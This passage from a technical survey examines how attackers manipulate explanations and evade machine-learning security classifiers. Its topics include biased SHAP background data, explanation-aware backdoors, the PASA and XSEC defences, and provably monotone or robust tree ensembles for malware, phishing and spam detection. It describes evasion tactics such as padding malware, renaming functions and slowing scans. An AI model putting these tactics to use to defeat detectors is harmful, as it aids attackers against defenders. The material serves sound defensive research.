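Biased sampling manipulates SHAP explanations through their background data, so a defender who receives this data from someone else can test whether it looks like a fair sample of known, trustworthy data.

For example, suppose that 75% of pages in the trusted data use HTTPS. In a linear model, a page without HTTPS then gets an attribution of $-0.75w$ for that feature, where $w$ is the feature's weight. The share in a fair sample of $n$ pages varies by chance, and a standard test at the 5% level accepts a deviation of up to

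$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{n}}$$

With 100 background pages, the attacker can lower the share by up to 0.085 without failing the test, which shrinks the attribution by about 11%. With 1,000 pages, the attacker can shrink the attribution by only about 4%. A larger background sample reduces how much the attacker can change the attribution, but it makes SHAP slower.

Testing one feature at a time is not enough for tree ensembles or neural networks, because their attributions also depend on which values occur together. An attacker could keep every feature's average correct while changing the combinations. The sampling attack is designed to pass such tests, and none of the 21 defences in Baniecki and Biecek's table is paired with it. Choosing the background data independently is still safer.

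Noppel knows of only one method designed to remove explanation-aware backdoors from a trained network. It replaces the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, with layers that rescale each channel separately. Nobody has established whether this method would work against an attacker who expected it.

### Using attributions as an alarm

Some defences detect attacks by the changes they cause in explanations, rather than trying to prevent those changes. Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024) describe one such detector, PASA, in *Poster*. It adds noise to an input and measures how much the network's prediction and its integrated-gradients attributions each change. It learns the normal range of both changes from harmless inputs, so it needs no examples of attacks, and it rejects an input if either change falls outside its normal range.

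The two measurements complement each other. *PASA* (2024) found that, on CIFAR-10, the prediction was the better signal for one network and the attributions were better for another. PASA's detection scores were on average 14% better on CIFAR-10 and 35% better on ImageNet than those of earlier detectors that also learn without examples of attacks.

*PASA* also tests its detector against an attacker who uses a method similar to ADV² to try to imitate normal attributions. The attack fooled the classifier on all 1,000 images. PASA's AUC fell to 0.75, which means it ranks an altered image as more suspicious than a normal one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bhusal and colleagues report a drop of 25–30% and note that PASA still did better than the other detectors.

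PASA may be weaker than this test showed. The attacker tried to copy the normal attributions, but PASA measures how attributions respond to noise, so an attacker who optimised for that response directly might do better. Bhusal and colleagues also found PASA less effective against attacks that limit the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, because integrated gradients were barely sensitive to them.

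AUC covers every possible alarm threshold, including many that would produce far more false alarms than analysts in a SOC could handle. The tests included some non-image data, but the published gains and the imitation attack are for images. If a network has a backdoor that forges attributions, PASA would also be relying on a signal that the attacker had trained the network to produce.

Noppel suggests a more direct check, which nobody seems to have tried on individual attacks. Researchers judge explanation methods by removing the top-ranked features and seeing whether the score falls. If an explanation is forged, removing the features it names should barely change the score. An analyst could run this test on a single alert, but existing measures average over many inputs to reduce noise, so the result for one input may be unclear. A scaffolding attack would probably pass the test, because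 the altered input could look artificial and go to the decoy.

### Models that explain themselves

The remaining option is to do without a separate explanation method. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a neural network that computes its verdict and explanation together. Unlike most of the defences above, XSEC was developed for security data.

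During training, XSEC learns ten prototypes for each class, which are typical patterns expressed as lists of numbers. Each prototype has a mask $m_j$ of values close to 0 or 1 that selects a small group of features. To classify an input, XSEC applies each mask, passes the selected features through a neural network called the encoder, and measures the distance $d_j$ between the result and the prototype. The similarity score is

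$$s_j=\log\frac{d_j^2+1}{d_j^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The similarity scores alone determine the verdict. For the explanation, XSEC takes the $n$ best-matching prototypes of the predicted class and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity:

$$w=\sum_{j\in\text{top }n}s_j\,m_j$$

The masks don't change after training, which limits what an attacker can make the explanation show. With $n=3$, the setting that generally worked best, there are only 120 ways to choose three of a class's ten masks. An attacker can push XSEC from one combination to another but cannot produce an arbitrary ranking. The encoder also has a built-in limit on how quickly its output can change, so XSEC applies the bounded-rate idea inside the model.

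The explanation is still incomplete because it shows which groups of features matched but not how the encoder, an ordinary neural network, combined them.

Shreekumar and colleagues tested XSEC on five datasets and compared it with other neural networks, including a convolutional one (CNN):

| Dataset | Accuracy, XSEC | Accuracy, CNN | False positives, XSEC | False positives, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
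| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 0.70% | 0.00% |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.45% | 7.10% | 3.10% |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.45% | 1.10% | 0.95% |
| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 96.53% | 1.32% | 0.89% |
| Types of network attack | 99.92% | 99.96% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The paper describes the loss of performance as minimal, which is fair for the two network datasets. But XSEC more than doubled the false positives on phishing websites, which would matter to a team already short of time.

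They then attacked the explanations on the phishing data, using a version of Dombrowski and colleagues' method that tries to change the explanation in any way instead of matching a chosen target. The verdict stayed the same for 99.55% of pages. The average cosine similarity between explanations before and after the attack was 0.754 for XSEC and 0.131 for LIME. If XSEC's masks were equally large, equally weighted and didn't overlap, swapping one of three would give a similarity of 0.67, so the attack may well have replaced a prototype on many pages.

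The comparison with LIME overstates XSEC's advantage, because XSEC always gives the same explanation for the same input and LIME does not. Without any attack, LIME's top ten features overlapped by only 56% between two runs on the same phishing data, so part of its low score may come from this randomness. Shreekumar and colleagues say that their results do not establish robustness against attacks adapted to XSEC, such as those that aim to change which prototypes match best. The attack they tested also altered feature values without building real pages.

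A self-explaining model offers little protection against a malicious supplier. Noppel reports early demonstrations of explanation-aware backdoors in ProtoPNet, an image classifier that also uses prototypes.

XSEC can also accurately explain a classification that rests on a bad reason. On the intrusion data, it relied heavily on the minimum "time to live", a counter in each packet that limits how many network hops it can make. Most benign traffic in that dataset had a value of 31, and XSEC classified one malicious connection with the same value as benign. The sender of a packet sets the counter's starting value, so an intruder may be able to produce this match deliberately. The explanation listed the counter among its top features, so an engineer could find the shortcut and remove it.

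## Can a learned rule-based classifier be proved hard to evade?

An engineer who finds a shortcut like XSEC's reliance on the time-to-live counter can fix that one weakness, but a proof that a whole class of evasions cannot work would be a stronger defence. Such proofs are most practical for tree ensembles and rule sets, because their outputs depend on a finite list of thresholds that a solver can search completely.

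### One input or every input

A classifier is locally robust at an input $x$ if no change up to some distance $\varepsilon$ flips its verdict there:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon:\quad F(x')=F(x)$$

Zaro's proofs about intrusion detectors were local, because the solver examined one recorded flow at a time. Researchers usually report the share of test inputs that pass. That share predicts the classifier's performance after deployment only if later inputs resemble the test data. In security they often don't, because malware keeps changing and an attacker can deliberately start from a file unlike any in the test set.

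A global robustness property holds for every possible input, including malware that nobody has written yet. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes the most direct version, in which small changes never affect the classification of any input. No useful classifier could satisfy this version, because a series of small changes can turn a malicious input into a harmless one, and the classification must change at some step. Practical global properties are therefore weaker. They limit how far the score can move, apply only when the classifier is confident, or rule out changes in only one direction.

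Even a global property protects only against malware that the classifier would have detected without the attacker's changes. It would not have helped with the unfamiliar attacks that Zaro's detectors missed.

### Monotonicity

Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's score, where zero or more means malicious. The classifier is monotone in feature $j$ if, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$x_j\le x'_j\ \text{ and }\ x_i=x'_i\ \text{for all}\ i\ne j\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x)\le f(x')$$

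If a classifier is monotone in a feature that counts something suspicious, raising that feature can never lower the score. This prevents attackers from evading detection by padding malware with harmless code, as long as the padding only raises monotone features. It also rules out glitches, which are narrow ranges where a more suspicious value gets a lower score.

Attackers can still remove suspicious features. The earlier two-tree port-scan detector is monotone, since its score never falls as the connection rate rises, but the scanner evaded it by slowing down and stretching its connections. The phishers in Allagan and colleagues' study also only removed warning signs, so monotonicity would not have ruled out any of their evasions. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone classifiers had the best proven protection against insertions, but that models trained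 against both insertions and deletions withstood unrestricted attacks better.

Monotonicity also makes detection harder, because the classifier can no longer treat harmless features as evidence that a file is benign. If a legitimate app has every feature of a malicious one plus others, a monotone classifier can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the legitimate one.

Monotonicity is fairly easy to prove for tree ensembles, because if no tree's output falls as a feature rises, their sum doesn't fall either. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) used this on a model of earthquake damage. Checking the model's 100 trees separately took under a second per tree, while checking the whole ensemble at once took 480 seconds. Monotonicity is harder to prove for neural networks. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision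 Problems* (2026), checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is as hard as certifying its robustness.

### Clauses and five properties

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, wanted guarantees beyond monotonicity. They designed a classifier called a logic ensemble, which is a list of clauses. Each clause has some conditions on features and a value $R_k$, and it adds that value to the score when all its conditions hold:

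$$f(x)=\sum_k R_k\,l_k(x)$$

Here $l_k(x)$ is 1 if $x$ meets every condition of clause $k$, and 0 otherwise. Any tree ensemble can be written this way, with one clause per leaf. In a single tree, exactly one leaf applies to each input, but here any number of clauses can apply at once.

The properties distinguish features by how easily an attacker can change them. A low-cost feature, such as the number of tweets an account has sent, is one that an attacker can set to almost any value with little time, effort or money.

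| Property | What must hold for every input |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a chosen feature never lowers the score, or never raises it if the feature is a sign of innocence |
| Stability | Changing one low-cost feature to any value moves the score by at most $c$ |
| High confidence | If the classifier is at least 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing one low-cost feature can't make the verdict benign |
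| Redundancy | The same holds if the attacker changes several low-cost features from one group, so evasion requires changes in at least two groups |
| Small neighbourhood | If no feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$ standard deviations, the score moves by at most $c\,\varepsilon$ |

A classifier that gave every input the same score would satisfy all five, so the proofs mean little without the accuracy figures.

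### Finding a violation and training it away

Chen and colleagues explain the training with a simplified detector for cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such pages often use WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and several web workers, which run tasks in parallel. The detector uses only these two features. One clause adds −1.99 to the score if a page doesn't use WebAssembly and has at most one web worker. The training is meant to make the score monotone in the number of web workers.

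1. A solver looks for a pair of pages that violates the property. As in Kantchelian and colleagues' programme for finding the cheapest evasion, yes-or-no variables represent the tests. But that programme starts from a known input, while here both pages are unknown. The solver needs a page $x'$ that has more web workers than $x$, is otherwise the same, and satisfies $\sum_k R_k\,l_k(x)>\sum_k R_k\,l_k(x')$.
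2. It finds two pages that both use WebAssembly. The page with three web workers scores lower than the page with one.
3. One clause applies to each page, with values $R_1$ for the page with one worker and $R_2$ for the page with three. The counterexample becomes the constraint $R_1\le R_2$, which also covers every other pair of pages to which the same two clauses apply.
4. The classifier trains for one pass through the data, using smooth approximations of its sharp conditions so that gradients can guide the changes. The software then moves the values to the nearest ones that satisfy the constraint. If training left $R_1$ at 1.4 and $R_2$ at 1.0 (invented numbers), both would become 1.2.
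5. The sharp conditions return and the solver searches again. This time no violating pair exists, which proves the property for every possible page.

Training a larger classifier may take many such rounds, each keeping all the earlier constraints. Once the proof succeeds, XGBoost adds another tree to improve accuracy, and the search for violations starts again. Training can also fail if no values satisfy all the constraints.

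The search also works on hand-written rules. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses a similar one to prove that, under its rules for assessing risk, stronger security controls never make an attack look more feasible.

### Results on three datasets

Chen and colleagues used 4,000 web pages to study cryptojacking, along with 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 examples of links posted on Twitter. To judge what Twitter features cost, they collected 6,125 advertisements for accounts from an underground forum. Prices rose with the number of followers. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those advertised with longer names. They therefore required that the spam score never rise with more followers or fall with a longer name.

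| Dataset | Classifier | Attacks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | Ordinary XGBoost | 100% | 0.3% |
| Cryptojacking | Logic ensemble, four properties | 100% | 3.2% |
| Spam accounts | Ordinary XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Spam accounts | Monotone XGBoost | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Spam accounts | Logic ensemble, monotonicity only | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Spam accounts | Logic ensemble, five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |
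| Spam links | Ordinary XGBoost | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Spam links | Monotone XGBoost | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Spam links | Logic ensemble, monotonicity only | 96.3% | 3.5% |
| Spam links | Logic ensemble, high confidence only | 97.6% | 5.4% |

For spam accounts, proving all five properties lowered the detection rate by 5.4 percentage points and raised the false-positive rate by 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues call the effect on performance modest, but the classifier missed 18.4% of spam accounts instead of 13.0%. For cryptojacking, the false-positive rate rose about tenfold, which would mean many more false alarms on a network where nearly every page is harmless. Chen and colleagues report no spam-link classifier that combines the properties.

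A team that only needs monotonicity can use XGBoost's built-in version, which did better than the logic ensemble on both Twitter datasets. It also trains much faster. Ordinary XGBoost trained in about a minute, while the logic ensembles took a median of 25 minutes on cryptojacking, 29 hours on spam accounts and three days on spam links.

The high-confidence property has a clearer benefit, because it lets a classifier use low-cost features without depending on them too much. The logic ensemble detected 97.6% of spam links, while a tree ensemble of the same size that ignored those features detected 79.9%.

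Adversarial training made boosted trees and learned firewall rules harder to evade, but it does not prove that a classifier is hard to evade. Chen and colleagues trained neural networks on attacked inputs to satisfy the same properties locally. On spam links, they found that every one of those networks violated the global properties.

### How much the constants allow

The strength of a proved property depends on the numbers in it. If the score converts to a probability in the usual way, $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, then 98% certainty corresponds to a score of 3.9. The stability constant for spam accounts was 8, so a spammer who changed one low-cost feature could lower the score from 3.9 to −4.1, or a 2% probability of spam, without violating stability. In a classifier trained for stability alone, reducing the constant to 2 lowered detection from 86.0% to 83.3% and raised false positives from 2.1% to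 2.9%.

The high-confidence property closes this gap for accounts that the classifier labels with at least 98% confidence, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many spam accounts reach that level. Redundancy extends the protection only to changes within one group of features. A spammer can easily change two groups by sending fewer tweets and putting links in a smaller share of them.

On cryptojacking, the constants are so strict that the high-confidence property holds only because the classifier never gives a page a 98% probability of being malicious. All seven features had to be stable with a constant of 0.1, so changing every feature can move the score by at most 0.7. Some pages score below zero, so every page must score below 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 67%.

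### Making evasion expensive instead

An earlier method from the same lead author raises the cost of evasion without proving anything about all inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, start by rating how costly it is for an attacker to raise each feature and, separately, to lower it. The ratings run from negligible to high and determine how far the attacker can move a feature:

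$$x_j-l_j\ \le\ x'_j\ \le\ x_j+h_j$$

An ordinary tree chooses the threshold that best separates malicious examples from benign ones. The cost-aware version assumes that an attacker will move examples across the threshold wherever the limits allow, and chooses the threshold that does best in that worst case:

$$\text{gain}=s(I)-\max_{I'_L,\,I'_R}\,s(I'_L,I'_R)$$

$I$ is the set of examples that reach this point in the tree, and $s$ measures how mixed the classes are. The maximum covers every way the attacker could divide the examples between the left and right branches. There are too many divisions to check, so the algorithm takes the examples the attacker can move, one at a time, and puts each on the side that makes the split worse. In an illustration with six examples, the threshold that separates the classes perfectly without an attack classifies only four correctly under attack, while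 another threshold classifies five correctly in both cases.

They tested the method on the same collection of Twitter spam links. The costly changes included those that would force a spammer to rent more "bulletproof" servers, whose operators tolerate criminal content. An exact solver then found the lowest-cost evasion of each model, using the same relative costs as in training.

| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Average cost of evasion, relative to ordinary training |
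|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 1 |
| Cost-aware, narrow limits | 98.24% | 2.05% | 9.9 |
| Cost-aware, wider limits | 96.54% | 4.09% | 10.6 |
| Older method, same limit for every feature | 91.89% | 11.96% | 15.6 |

The paper emphasises the 10.6-fold increase, but the narrow limits seem the better choice, because they gave nearly the same protection with half the false positives. Widening the limits didn't reliably add protection, and the widest in that group of experiments raised the cost only 3.4 times. The robust models also had 150 trees and the ordinary model only 30, so the comparison isn't entirely like for like. Even at a higher average cost, a spammer who is willing to bear it can still evade the classifier.

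### From feature values to real programs

A monotone classifier is safe against a real attacker only if the attacker's changes push the features in one direction. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) state this as a theorem in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. Suppose that whenever an attacker can turn program $z$ into $z'$, no feature falls, so that $\varphi(z)\le\varphi(z')$. If $f$ is monotone, then $f(\varphi(z))\le f(\varphi(z'))$, however many changes the attacker makes. They also prove that, conversely, any detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features.

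Many common features fail this condition. EMBER's features for Windows programs include the proportion of each byte value in the file, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes. If a byte value makes up 10% of a file, doubling the file's length this way cuts the proportion to 5%.

Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each model had detected. On the EMBER features, monotone boosted trees still detected 73.5% of the programs under all eight attacks, and ordinary ones detected 75.0%, so monotonicity gave no benefit. They then chose 40 features that are hard for an attacker to lower. With these features, the monotone trees were never evaded, but their AUC was only 76.2%. Ordinary trees on the same features reached an AUC of 92.3% and resisted evasion in 99.0% of cases, so choosing features carefully accounted for nearly all of the practical gain.

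Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced the loss of accuracy for Android malware. Their detector, MalSets, converts each DREBIN feature of an app, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of numbers. For each position $j$ in the list, it keeps only the largest value $\phi_j(s)$ among the app's features $s\in S$, and then adds up the results with weights that can't be negative:

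$$f(S)=b+\sum_j w_j\,\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge0$$

Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score can't fall. The conversion doesn't need to be monotone, so the network can learn more freely than if every weight had to be non-negative.

The detectors were trained on apps from 2021 and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly updates using 400 newly labelled apps each time. The strongest attack added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps.

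| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | Evaded, ordinary | F1, monotone | Evaded, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 | 0% |
| Neural network that adds up features | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 | 0% |
| Network that keeps the largest values (MalSets is the monotone version) | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 | 0% |

MalSets clearly improves on earlier monotone detectors, but it loses almost ten points of F1 when nobody is attacking. In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and the altered apps could enter the monthly updates. The ordinary version of the network learned from them and scored 36.7, just below MalSets at 38.4. When the attacker also lowered the apps' scores enough to keep them from being picked for labelling, the ordinary version fell to 30.3. The guarantee is therefore most useful against a persistent attacker who understands how the detector learns.

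Other researchers have extended such guarantees to more general neural networks. *SMiLE* (2025) trains networks that are proven to be monotonic, fair or robust, but its tests used general benchmarks such as handwritten digits, not security data.

### Costs, extraction errors and explanations

A proof that a classifier is hard to evade can be useless if it relies on a wrong judgement about which features are cheap to change. Allagan and colleagues rated a site's security certificate as cheap to change because Let's Encrypt issues certificates for free. A designer who assumed that certificates were expensive could prove a property that holds for the classifier but doesn't stop phishers. When Allagan and colleagues assumed that phishers cannot make slow-changing features, such as a domain's age, look fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of pages could no longer be used to evade tree ensembles that relied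 mainly on such features. A phisher who buys an old domain would break that assumption.

The proofs also take the extracted features as given. One cryptojacking feature records whether a page uses a hash function from a known list. If an attacker renames the function, the page still mines cryptocurrency but the feature drops from 1 to 0, and monotonicity allows the score to drop with it. The 2021 study accounts for this trick by listing the feature as low-cost, but that approach can't cover tricks nobody has thought of. Windows malware can also replace the system function CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx, which lowers one count and raises another. Gimenez and colleagues suggest adding the two counts together, and built a system that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. The system resisted attack in 96.0% of cases, but its guarantee covers only the kinds of change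 that appeared in training.

None of the five properties directly restricts the explanation. Stability restricts it indirectly, because if SHAP treats features as independent, a feature whose changes move the score by at most $c$ can't get an attribution larger than $c$. With a constant of 8, this bound hardly limits the attributions.

An attacker can still distort the explanation of a monotone classifier's verdict in many ways. The earlier malware rule is monotone in all four of its properties, yet signing the file changed the Shapley values without changing the verdict. Changes that only make a file look more suspicious can do the same. If a signed file is flagged for being packed and networked, removing the signature and adding a harmless registry edit halves the credit of those two properties and gives the edit as much credit as each of them.
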